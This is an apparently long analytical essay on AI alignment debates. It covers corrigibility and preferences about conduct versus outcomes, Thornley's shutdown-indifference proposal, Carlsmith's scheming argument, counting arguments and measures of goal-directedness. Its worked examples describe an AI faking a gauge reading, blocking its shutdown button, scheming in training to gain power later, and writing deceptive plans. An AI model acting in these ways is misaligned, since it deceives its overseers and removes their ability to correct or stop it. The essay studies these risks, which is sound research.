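In December 2021, while MIRI was still publishing the logs, Steven Byrnes's post *Consequentialism and corrigibility* distinguished preferences over future states, usually states long after the action is over, from all other preferences. The first kind are outcome preferences, and the second are conduct preferences. Yudkowsky's pizza eater looks foolish only if he cares solely about which slice he ends up with.

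A goal about outcomes can cover more than one date. Byrnes later explained that an agent that cares about the universe in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has preferences purely about future states, because its decision doesn't depend on what happens during the action.

He also gave an example of why the difference matters for safety. Suppose a superintelligence wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan may be to lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand that power to him at the end. If it instead wants him to keep power continuously, locking him up would violate that goal from the first day, and the AI would presumably let him correct it.

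Byrnes proposed that an AI could have both kinds of preference. It would score each plan on how well it matches the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it matches "the humans will remain in control", then combine the two scores. He didn't think either idea needed a formal definition. For example, people have a usable concept of going to a football game, which includes what they do now, what they will do later, and what they expect during and after the game. He expected future AIs to have such concepts too.

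A greenhouse can serve as an example. The owner tells the AI that runs it to switch off the irrigation pumps for a week. The AI expects this to hurt the tomatoes, and it has four options:

| Option | Expected harvest (kg) | "Owner remains in control" (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the pumps off at once | 700 | 10 |
| Explain the risk, then do what the owner decides | 800 | 9 |
| Leave the pumps on openly | 950 | 2 |
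| Leave the pumps on and fake the gauge | 1,000 | 0 |

An AI that cares only about the harvest will fake the gauge, while one that cares only about the owner's control will switch the pumps off at once. The two AIs rank the options in exactly opposite order. Explaining scores 9 rather than 10 on control because it can turn into pressure on the owner.

Suppose the AI adds the two columns together, counting each point of control as a fixed number of kilograms. If a point is worth 10 kg, faking the gauge still wins, with 1,000 against 890 for explaining. If a point is worth 50 kg, explaining wins with 1,250, and faking comes last. So the AI behaves well if the developers choose the second weight. But suppose they then give the same AI a greenhouse ten times the size. Explaining now scores 8,000 + 450 = 8,450, and faking the gauge scores 10,000. Faking wins because the harvest is ten times larger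 while the weight on leaving the owner in control is the same.

A minimum score avoids this problem. If the AI rejects every plan that scores below 8 for control and then picks the remaining plan with the largest harvest, it chooses to explain in both greenhouses. The danger is then that it scores control wrongly. An AI that can think of a million plans may find one that scores 8 but that the owner would be horrified to discover.

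Byrnes considered the worry that a capable AI would remove its own concern for human control, or build a successor without that concern. He replied that the AI would have to plan to do so, and that it would reject such a plan, like any other plan to take over, because it would score terribly on "the humans will remain in control". He thought such an AI would be only modestly less powerful than one that cared purely about the long term, and that it could still change its own code and pursue creative intermediate goals.

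### Objections to the proposal

Byrnes had supposed that earlier work on corrigibility considered only preferences over future states, but a commenter pointed out that it didn't. One paper, on making an AI indifferent to shutdown, defined rewards over whole histories. MIRI's own paper on corrigibility assigned utility to the entire sequence in a three-step model where the AI acts, observes something and acts again. The commenter suspected that preferences over future states were just a simplification for thought experiments. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read the first paper. But he still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their discussions, expected powerful AIs to care only about the long term and had not pictured an AI that also cared about other things.

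This concession weakens one reason for optimism about alternatives to outcome preferences. MIRI's researchers had allowed utility to depend on the sequence of events and still hadn't found a satisfactory design, so their failure is some evidence about those alternatives too.

Another commenter later argued that the proposal was far too abstract. If "the humans remain in control" is a coherent idea, the commenter said, Byrnes should be able to define it mathematically in a toy environment. If it isn't coherent, the part of a sufficiently capable AI that cares about outcomes would exploit the incoherence and end up deciding what happens. The commenter also asked how the AI's concern for human control would keep up as the AI grew more intelligent. An AI with only a sloppy grasp of corrigibility might try to improve its own definition, which would require it to think at length about how the definition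 could fail.

Byrnes answered that he could not formalise the concept of going to a football game either, yet human brains use it. He also said the commenter had mistaken the purpose of the post, which was to answer the claim that this line of research was doomed, not to present a design that works. Similarly, a mathematician who has no proof of a famous conjecture can still refute the claim that no proof of a certain type could settle it. Byrnes added that he had become somewhat more sceptical of this direction since he first wrote about it.

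He was right that the post refutes an impossibility claim. It shows that an AI can be good at reaching outcomes and still reject some plans because of what they involve. But Yudkowsky had said that the first powerful AIs would lack corrigibility by default, not that corrigibility was impossible. To answer that, Byrnes would need a reason to expect training to find the combined preference.

### Whether concern for conduct would last

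Byrnes returned to the subject in 2025, in *Foom & Doom 2*. One argument he discussed was that even if an AI starts out with both kinds of preference, its outcome preferences will squash the others as it reflects on itself.

A commenter preferred a different version of the argument. An AI that wants more human lives will build a successor with the same goal, since that is a way to get more human lives. An AI with a scruple against personally committing murder has no such reason to pass the scruple on, because its successor's murders would not be its own. The commenter compared such scruples to disgust at picking up insects, since someone who feels that disgust may be happy to have another person or a machine pick them up.

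Byrnes had two replies. First, some preferences about what happens along the way don't mention the agent, such as the wish that a person continuously retain power. An AI with that wish has good reason to give it to its successors. Second, even personal ideals may carry over to successors. Someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is a bad friend, even though he didn't pull the trigger. Byrnes was less sure of this second reply, and allowed that its notion of responsibility might have loopholes or not survive philosophical scrutiny.

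The commenter agreed that the wish for continuous power would be stable, but still called it consequentialist because the AI would choose its actions mainly for their consequences. By then they were disagreeing about the word, since both accepted that an AI could care about the whole course of events, not just the end. The successor argument does count against narrow scruples of the form "I must not do this myself", which are also the easiest to write as rules.

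### What Yudkowsky had meant

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 2* also disputed what Yudkowsky believed. Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky and some others seemed to expect superintelligences to behave like pure consequentialists, "at least as a strong default". He meant AIs whose preferences are all about future states, mainly in the distant future. The commenter who had raised the successor argument called this a straw man that none of Byrnes's links supported. The commenter said that nobody had argued that rational agents can care only about the distant future, and pointed out that people spend money on trips to theme parks.

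In his defence, Byrnes cited Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions, which discusses whether an AI will visibly act against its own preferences. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so Byrnes argued that an observer could not recognise such behaviour without assuming what the AI's preferences are about. He concluded that either Yudkowsky was assuming preferences over future states without saying so, or the essay was full of errors. The commenter replied that the essay usually does say what each agent wants, and that it allows people to value how they feel while deciding. The commenter also admitted having once thought the essay proved more about the dangers of AI than it does.

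A second commenter said that Yudkowsky used "consequentialism" for the search that new problems require. On this reading, Yudkowsky would assign utility to whole worlds or histories, not to future states, and Byrnes needed another word for what he was describing. The commenter suggested "farfuturepumping", but also thought Byrnes should write down the preference he had in mind. A utility function over histories with all the properties he wanted might be very complex, and training would then be unlikely to find it. Byrnes eventually deleted his claim about Yudkowsky and said he cared more about what was true than about who believed it.

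The 2021 logs don't contain the restriction to final states that the commenters objected to. Yudkowsky's first description of the search doesn't require the scored result to be a final state. In the second conversation he often spoke of "paths through time", which sounds like the commenters' histories, but the phrase is weaker evidence than it seems. In one place he said that a mind will have money pumped out of it unless it gives such paths a weight that determines how much it spends on preparing for them, and that this is why thinking beings regard some things as more likely than others. That weight is a probability, so the remark doesn't show whether the mind values the path or only where it leads.

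Yudkowsky's treatment of honour is better evidence, and it supports Byrnes. When presented with an agent that cares about conduct, Yudkowsky replied that either the agent's honour helps it reach a destination or optimisation for other outcomes would not have produced that honour. His reply doesn't rule out an agent that values honour for its own sake, but it assumes that the pursuit of destinations needs no further explanation. The shutdown argument also supports Byrnes, because a plan that corrects for every obstacle will correct for the operators only if the AI cares more about reaching the outcome than about deferring to them. Byrnes's original phrase, "at least as a strong default", was therefore a reasonable description of the 2021 conversations, but it would not have been reasonable to claim that Yudkowsky thought an AI could care only about outcomes.

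### Thornley's preferences about shutdown

Thornley had argued that the coherence theorems do not force an agent to rank every pair of options. In 2025 he made a formal proposal that relies on leaving some pairs unranked. He suggested training AIs to have preferences only between courses of events that end in shutdown at the same time. Such an AI may prefer making twenty paperclips to making ten if it is shut down on Tuesday in both cases, but it has no preference between a course of events that ends on Monday and one that ends on Tuesday.

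Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an AI will have made ten paperclips if it is shut down after one day and twenty if it is shut down after two. There is a 90% chance of shutdown after the first day. The AI could reduce that to 10% by blocking the button, but this would use enough wire to make one paperclip.

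| | Shut down after one day | Shut down after two days | Ordinary expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An ordinary maximiser weights the number of paperclips in each column by its probability, and blocks the button because that gives the higher expected total. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities and compares the two options within each column. Blocking the button would give it one paperclip fewer in both columns, so it leaves the button alone.

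An agent that meets this condition can search as hard as it likes for plans that produce paperclips, and it contains no rule against touching the button, but it has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown. The condition is therefore neither a plain preference about outcomes nor a rule about conduct. It is also precise enough to prove things about, unlike the idea that humans should remain in control.

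But it protects the button only because blocking it would mean making fewer paperclips. If the AI could bend the button's wire into an extra paperclip, it would pull the wire out, because it would then make eleven or twenty-one paperclips instead of ten or twenty. The AI also doesn't care when it is shut down, so it has no more reason to repair a broken button than the factory AI whose developers scored a shutdown at 100.

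## What arguments about deceptive AI require of a goal

None of these proposals would help if an AI merely acted, during training, as though it had the preferences its developers wanted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined this possibility at length. He calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The argument that training could produce one has four steps:

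1. The AI has an aim.
2. The aim concerns what happens after the training episode ends.
3. The AI understands its own training, including what earns reward.
4. It works for reward because it expects this to bring power that will later serve the aim.

Carlsmith assumes the first step. He considers AIs that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world, and he admits that this assumption isn't innocuous. The word "execute" already goes beyond the planning sense of "goal", since a route-finder makes plans but doesn't carry them out. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, but only for somewhat-better-than-human AIs that pursue goals coherently and understand their situation, so the estimate is no evidence that training will produce AIs of that kind.

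An *episode*, in the second step, is the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the AI to care about results. If episodes last a month, nothing that happens later can affect the reward, and training will penalise a longer-term aim whenever it reduces the AI's reward within the month. The planning sense of "goal" isn't enough here either. Suppose a model writes forestry plans, and a forester grades each one within the hour. A plan to plant oaks for felling in 2150 has a goal more than a century beyond the episode, but the model may not care what happens to the trees. To be a schemer, it would have to choose what it writes to bring about something after the grading.

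Training on the planning kind of goal could still lead to the pursuit kind. Carlsmith thinks that grading an AI's short-term behavior by its likely long-term results gets the AI used to thinking about the distant future. The graders also can't easily tell which long-term result it has come to care about. Or gradient descent might give an AI a long-term aim *because* the aim would make it work for reward. Carlsmith considers it a serious objection that gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which would have to improve the reward. He doesn't think it's decisive, because people have wrongly raised the same objection to the evolution of eyes.

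The third step requires knowledge but not a goal in either sense. A language model could describe exactly how its developers grade its answers without caring about the grades. Carlsmith expects AIs that work live on the public internet to have this knowledge by default, because it is useful for their tasks and easy to get. In 2021, Ngo was more doubtful that an AI would come to understand itself without considerable pressure.

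The fourth step requires the most of a goal. Carlsmith describes an assistant trained to answer short requests helpfully and honestly. Such an assistant might earn much of its reward through habits and tastes that involve little calculation. A schemer's good behavior would depend on a calculation that it leads to power, and the schemer would have to be ready to abandon that behavior when the time came. Carlsmith also gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts flexibly to win, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to play well *as part of a strategy for gaining power*. An AI can therefore be good at a hard task, and have a goal in the planning sense, without being nearly as goal-directed as scheming requires.

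Scheming also has to pay. Suppose an AI could get N units of what it wants by ignoring the training task now. If it behaves well instead, there is a probability *p* that its aim survives training, and a probability *q* that it then gains enough power to get V units. Behaving well is the better choice if

*p* × *q* × V > N

With N = 10, V = 1,000 and *q* = 5%, the AI should behave well if *p* is 50%, because it can then expect 25 units, more than the 10 it could take now. If *p* is only 10%, it can expect just 5 and should take the 10. Carlsmith doubts that *p* would be high, because training keeps changing an AI after it starts to pretend. He also credits Katja Grace with the point that once an AI is pretending, its behavior no longer depends on which aim it has, so training doesn't hold the aim in place and it may drift.

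### Instrumental strategies as facts about the world

Yudkowsky's 2021 argument did not start from an AI with its own aim. He told Ngo that instrumental strategies and resistance to correction are contained in the fact that certain outputs of his imaginary time machine really do lead to more paperclips. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky log, he places the danger "in the territory itself", not in anyone's map of it.

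For a strategy A, such as gaining money or staying switched on, the claim is that for most outcomes *o* that are hard to reach,

P(*o* | A) > P(*o* | not A)

A spare key makes it easier to get into a house, whether the person holding it is a plumber or a burglar. This is because of how locks work, and it would be true even if nobody wanted to go in. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* adds that means-end reasoning can find the means to "a free choice of end", so an AI with a harmless-sounding end could still find harmful means useful.

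But a system will use such a strategy only if it searches among options that include it. Rattling a human opponent helps win chess games, and that is a fact about the world too, but an ordinary chess program will never discover it because it searches only through legal moves. Yudkowsky's claim therefore helps predict what a strong search over actions in the real world would find. It doesn't show that training will produce such a search; he argued for that separately.

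The claim also covers some kinds of deception better than others. Lying to a guard helps almost anyone who wants to get past him, whereas an AI gains from behaving well in training only if its aim will survive the training and would be served by the power. Whether that strategy works is still a fact about the world, but it depends partly on the AI, and *p* might be too low.

### Deceptive plans from a planner with nothing to hide

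A system that only writes plans can produce deception without having any lasting interest in it. Suppose a supermarket chain asks for a plan to win permission for a new store, and the plan most likely to work includes paying for a fake residents' group. The planner needn't want the store, and if the store's opponents ask for help the next day, it may well advise them to expose the group. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that decides things. The other observes that the problem therefore affects an oracle that only prints plans, as well as an AI with an agenda.

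The planner might also mislead its own reader. Suppose two versions of a plan would each succeed 60% of the time if followed. The honest version mentions a distasteful step, and readers follow it half the time. The other version disguises the step, and readers follow it 90% of the time. If developers score plans by how well they would work when followed, both versions score 0.6. If they score plans by how often the outcome happens, the honest version scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the disguised one scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so training favours the disguise.

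Ngo saw a similar problem during the second session. He predicted Yudkowsky would say that feedback on plans produces plans that get good feedback, not plans that are good. Yudkowsky rephrased this as the system steering towards the outcome in which people press "approve". But he said that even if developers avoided this problem and got exactly the planner they asked for, its plans would still steer towards some outcome. He added that a plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in a hypothetical situation might do the same to the people who read it in the real one.

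The disguised plan comes close to the pursuit sense of "goal", since a planner that predicts its reader's reaction uses an aim to choose its output in its actual situation. But that aim can end with the request, and then the planner has no reason to write honest plans during testing and save the deceptive ones for later, so testers who know what to look for can catch it. A schemer does have that reason, which is why Carlsmith considers scheming the scariest form of misalignment. He also describes an intermediate case, in which an AI seeks only the reward for the current episode. It might fake good behavior or even try to seize control to get that reward, especially if the episode is long.

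### Ninety-nine per cent and one per cent

Later in the second session, Ngo asked whether training could make the manipulative part of an AI's planning small. He first imagined a planner whose plans were so heavily simplified that only the broad details got through. He suggested that each plan would have one component that cooperates with the person carrying it out and another that works against them. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the Good Part. Ngo said he didn't think the two were separable or different in kind, but he thought one might be much larger than the other.

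Yudkowsky didn't think an AI would sort its thoughts this way. He said that the line between the two is sharp in Ngo's map but not in the territory or in the AI's own map. For the paperclip time machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people next to it are both outputs that lead to paperclips.

Yudkowsky also said that the danger comes from the work people want done, regardless of how the AI does it. Ngo agreed that this was the right way to reason about the limit of advanced capabilities. But he was asking about systems just clever enough to make plans and do research beyond human ability, and whether training could hold manipulation to 1% of such a system's time. He stressed that the problem and the manipulation needn't be basic categories for the AI. People, he argued, have no basic division between moving around and thinking about things, but evolution still gave them a significant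 internal split between the two.

Soares suspected a misunderstanding, because he didn't think Yudkowsky was talking about the limit of advanced capabilities. He suggested that answering Ngo's question might help. Yudkowsky then replied that spending 1% on thinking about how to kill the operators would be lethal, because that is enough time to complete the thought.

Yudkowsky was right that a percentage is the wrong measure. If an engineer spent 1% of a forty-hour week working out how to poison her colleagues, she would have twenty-four minutes for it, whereas an AI that did a century's worth of engineering would have a year. But Ngo had asked about manipulation. Yudkowsky answered about killing, and assumed that the AI is clever enough to find a way to kill people and that doing so would serve whatever it is aiming at.

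The line is also as blurred as Yudkowsky said. Someone who writes assembly instructions has to guess where her readers will go wrong, and the same guesses would help her mislead them. Training an AI to write usable plans will therefore teach it some of what it needs to manipulate people.

Ngo's question still stands, because it was about how training shapes a system's internal workings, and a time machine has none that training could shape. A chess program spends no effort on unsettling its opponent, so training or design can at least sometimes keep a strong search from reasoning about people. It is harder to say whether they can do this for a system that writes plans for people to follow, and neither man offered evidence about it. Ngo would need the share of effort spent on such reasoning to be too small for the system ever to complete a harmful thought, and 1% was a poor choice of number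 for that.

### Belrose and Pope against goal realism

Carlsmith's case for taking scheming seriously relies partly on a counting argument. Almost any long-term aim could lead an AI to behave well in training, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific aim. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward, and other things equal, we should expect training to find one.

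*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 problems out of 100 million. The number of rules that fit those 992 problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these rules give useless answers to the other problems. The network still learned to answer problems it hadn't seen. Belrose and Pope conclude that one can't treat every possible result of training as equally likely.

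In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to be found at random. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), Alex Turner sided with Belrose and Pope and thought that only "flimsy arguments" supported the idea of deceptive AI.

Belrose and Pope then turned to *goal realism*, the view that a network contains a distinct goal that explains its behavior. Belrose later described this part as "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still thought some kind of counting was legitimate. If training in effect filled a "goal slot" first and the AI's behavior followed from it, one might count the goals that could fill the slot. Belrose and Pope prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people may describe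 the resulting behavior as pursuing a goal. If that is right, there is no slot and so no set of possible goals to count.

Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. One might say it "wants" to avoid lawsuits. But if it considers more and more plans, they expect it to choose something like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery, because that plan doesn't look especially like the past plans that avoided lawsuits.

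The example shows that a program can contain what its makers call an objective without pursuing the corresponding outcome in the world. But the example works because the second program scores plans by how they look and doesn't forecast what they will do. A system that forecast the consequences accurately could find that blackmail would prevent lawsuits. Yudkowsky's argument was about searches that find what works, so the hospital system is a weak search in his sense and not a counterexample.

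Carlsmith himself thought it quite likely that an AI's aims and abilities would be "messy", with no clear separation between them. He imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to help them. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion affects what he notices and how firmly he handles the animals. If AIs are like Bob, those that pretend will get less reward, and training will tend to select against them.

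### Byrnes's reply

After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Steven Byrnes replied to Belrose and Pope in a comment on their essay. He argued that counting goals is equivalent to favouring simple ones. A specification that reads "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that reads "the goal is" and leaves the rest to whatever is in memory. The shorter specification is simpler and can be completed in many more ways. An argument that favours simplicity in this way doesn't imply that networks will fail to generalise, because simple rules that generalise also get more weight.

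He accepted that scheming takes complicated long-term planning, which most possible networks can't do. But he said that anyone who asks about a powerful AI has already assumed that training produced that ability. He agreed that if something else made an AI unable to scheme, counting would be negligible evidence for doom. He also wasn't sure that scheming was a good way to think about the best language models of the time.

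This answers the comparison with addition better than it answers the attack on goal realism. Byrnes's illustration has a blank where the goal goes, but Belrose and Pope deny that an AI has a separate slot for a goal. If an AI's aims consist of thousands of habits that training shaped together with its abilities, there may be no separate goal that could be set by chance.

Other commenters continued the dispute after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. One objected to a claim on the book's website that an AI may steer towards something unintended "because there are many ways to perform well in training". The commenter argued that much of deep learning works only because networks usually generalise as people hope. Another replied that even after weighting by simplicity, the unwanted ways to generalise vastly outweigh the wanted ones. He gave no calculation, and nobody yet knows the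 right weights for a large network.

### The 2021 argument without a distinct goal

Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 debate relied relatively little on goal realism. He had warned Ngo against looking for consequentialism in particular neurons, and in his example a cat catches mice through many small adjustments that no single goal directs. He also worried that people would imagine a "bone-deep difference of agentiness" between a planner that solves hypothetical problems and one that acts on real ones. Belrose and Pope similarly complain that the word "objective" encourages people to project "wanting" onto a program. Even if there are no goal slots, a plan that works against every obstacle steers towards an outcome, money and access help with most outcomes, and a plan can deceive people even if the planner doesn't care.

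The idea that a capable system is easy to redirect is more open to doubt. Yudkowsky's hypothetical planner becomes dangerous when someone gives it the real world as its situation, but it is designed to take its goal and situation as inputs. A network made of habits might need extensive retraining before it could pursue a new outcome equally well. MIRI's "free choice of end" would then describe what is possible in principle, but would be weak evidence of what training is likely to produce. An AI without a distinct aim would also find it harder to protect its aim from training, which lowers *p*.

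Scheming remains possible even so. Spies work for years in governments they despise, though nobody has found a goal slot in the human brain. According to AI Impacts, Shah doubted that AI systems would divide neatly into an objective and a model of the world, but he also thought that if misaligned AI did cause human extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved. Belrose and Pope's view also allows for scheming, since they hold that a difference in goals must appear as a difference in behavior in *some* possible situation. For a schemer, that could be the first situation in which it has a real chance to seize power, and developers can't safely include that situation in training.

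Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% estimate is conditional on a coherently goal-directed AI that understands its situation. The two estimates would be consistent if the chance of getting such an AI were 0.4% (0.1% ÷ 25%). Few people who expect AI to carry out long projects on its own would put that chance so low, so the gap probably also reflects a disagreement about what such an AI would be like.

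In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book by questioning whether developers need AIs with long-term aims at all. He agreed that strange drives in a powerful AI could be catastrophic. But he was less worried, especially about AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research, because developers don't have to give these AIs long-term goals that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. In *Scheming AIs* he had acknowledged some pressure towards long-term aims, because companies want AIs to pursue results such as a year's profit. Even a developer who trains an AI only to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb that won't go off for ten years.

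## Do more capable AI systems act more consistently toward outcomes?

In 2021 no AI could work alone on a long project, so Ngo and Yudkowsky had to argue about what later systems would be like. Some of those systems now exist, and researchers have measured how long a task they can finish, how fully they use their abilities on it, and whether they consistently err in one direction.

### The expectations of 2021

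In the first Ngo and Yudkowsky log, Ngo described an AI scientist that loses track of its task after a week or a month. He thought developers could get one by training agents in environments where a long attention span brings no benefit. But developers would have had to want such agents, and Byrnes later observed that investors were paying for agents with long attention spans.

Ngo also expected people to produce a very large amount of data that rewards AIs for following human instructions, and they did. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) mentions that developers now often train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It is harder to tell whether this training makes models aim to obey in the sense Ngo had in mind, because a model that only acted obedient would earn the same rewards.

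Yudkowsky suspected that stacking more layers on GPT-3 would not by itself lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". OpenAI began rolling out a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but this doesn't test his suspicion, because OpenAI also trains its models by reinforcement learning. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hot Mess of AI* that language models are not optimisers before such training and have to be trained to act like them. This mildly supports Yudkowsky. Ngo's evidence from GPT-3 still holds, because language models learned a good deal of reasoning from text before any reinforcement learning, but it reveals less about systems trained in both ways.

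Newer models have something like the setting that Yudkowsky expected people to turn up. They write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can let them reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning improved scores on difficult science questions. Higher scores are far from what Yudkowsky feared, but he was right that developers would want a setting they could turn up.

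His guess of less than five years between roughly human-level AI and world-ending AI can't be checked yet. People don't agree on whether the human-level period has begun. Even if it began with GPT-6 Astra, the five years wouldn't end until September 2031.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled about every 89 days.

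In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would still be above four hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

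Sixteen hours is two working days, so these tasks are too short to show what happens over the week or month that Ngo spoke of. As a rough estimate, suppose a model completes half of all 16-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. It would then complete about 18% (0.5^2.5) of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and about 0.1% (0.5^10) of tasks that take a 160-hour month. On this assumption, models still resemble Ngo's forgetful scientist, though they have become able to handle longer tasks. The success rates would be higher for a model that repairs its mistakes and lower for one whose mistakes pile up.

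The horizon is also measured by how long tasks take people. A model may finish a 16-hour task much faster, so the horizon is partly a measure of difficulty. A task can take a person two days because it has many interdependent steps, or because it requires knowledge the person has to look up and the model already has. Only tasks of the first kind test whether the model can keep to a plan.

Finishing long tasks is still good evidence of goals in the planning sense. A programming job of several hours includes failed tests and misleading error messages, so a model that usually gets to working code can reliably produce a series of actions that leads there despite these obstacles. Agents that edit files and run programs also fit the pursuit sense better than a route-finder does. But METR's time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent would drop the job if the user cancelled it, or whether the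 aim is kept in the model or in a program outside it.

### Notes, counters and reminders

A language model usually works inside a *harness*, a program that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes and stores the results. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, finds that the harness may limit the length of tasks an agent can complete more often than the model does. The same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness.

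Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple kind of persistence in *Push Your Agent*. They asked agents for a set number of distinct valid items and had a separate program check the work. An agent might submit the same item twice or say it had finished when it had not. On one kind of task, agents succeeded 69–78% of the time when the harness kept track of what they had already found. On another, they succeeded 25–50% of the time when the harness kept a list of outstanding work, in settings where agents using the standard harness never completed a task.

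In these tests, much of the apparent determination came from the harness. It is reasonable to say that the model and harness together pursue the requested number, since the combined system resumes work whenever the count is too low, but this does not show that the model alone would pursue it.

Ngo gave chief executive as an example of a job that needs coherence over long periods, and researchers have since built tests in which a model runs a company. *YC-Bench* (2026) has an agent manage a simulated start-up for a year, over hundreds of turns. The agent sees only the last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notebook. If it doesn't write down which clients are out to harm it, it repeats costly mistakes with them.

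The notebook substitutes for a skill that Ngo thought a model would have to learn in training. Yudkowsky had warned on the first day that limiting an AI's attention can fail if anything it still sees depends on earlier events and so carries information about them, and a notebook is the clearest example. Operators who want long projects done will provide a notebook themselves, so the lack of long-term memory is weak protection.

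Notes don't solve every problem with long tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models can fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Models in that test can build up successes fairly steadily, whereas *CEO-Bench* (2026) is meant to be harder, because an agent has to make large investments that pay off only much later, while the market changes and some of the facts are hidden. A more elaborate harness can also make agents do worse, as happened in *CEO-Bench* with Claude Code and Codex, two popular coding harnesses in which agents took fewer turns per simulated day.

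### Measuring goal-directedness

Success depends on ability as well as on aim, so researchers have tried to measure the aim more directly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, took up an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps to predict what it does. They compare two predictions of a system's behavior. One assumes that it acts at random. The other assumes that it seeks a given outcome with some level of competence, and they choose the level that fits the behavior best. For a single choice, the score is

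Σₐ P(*a*) × ln(M(*a*) / R(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is how often the system takes action *a*, M(*a*) is how often the best-fitting goal-seeker would take it, and R(*a*) is how often a random chooser would. The natural logarithm, ln, is positive when the goal-seeker would take the action more often than the random chooser would.

Their example is a mouse that can run left or right, with cheese on one side. If it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model of a goal-seeker also does so 80% of the time, and the score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum with two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the score depends only on how much the cheese's position helps to predict which way the mouse runs.

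MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid where wind can blow an agent towards a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. They then tested an agent that played perfectly, and enlarged the area that counted as success. Its score for reaching that area fell as the area grew, because the area became easier to reach by accident.

Shah's observation that any behavior maximises something is a problem for the measure. An agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about states of the world, not goals about the agent's own actions. This is much like naming the outcome in advance, but the result then depends on which outcomes the researchers think to name. A system that aims at something they left out may appear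 to have no goal.

They also prove that if a system can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, as a student might affect her career only through her exam results, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Researchers therefore don't have to wait years to find signs of a distant aim. But no such score can show whether the student wants good marks for their own sake or for what they will bring, which is the distinction that matters for scheming.

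Everitt and colleagues separated aim from ability in a different way. Shah was one of the authors. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives an average of 15 cm. The model can measure heights well enough to reach 17.2 cm, but its towers average 16.1 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.1 / 2.2, or 0.5. A less capable model that could reach only 16.1 cm would score 1 for the same result.

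Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately to find out what a model could do. In one task, a model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained a random error, so an accurate measurement required several readings. In other tasks, it had to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while some of its moves went wrong and irrelevant text interrupted it. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

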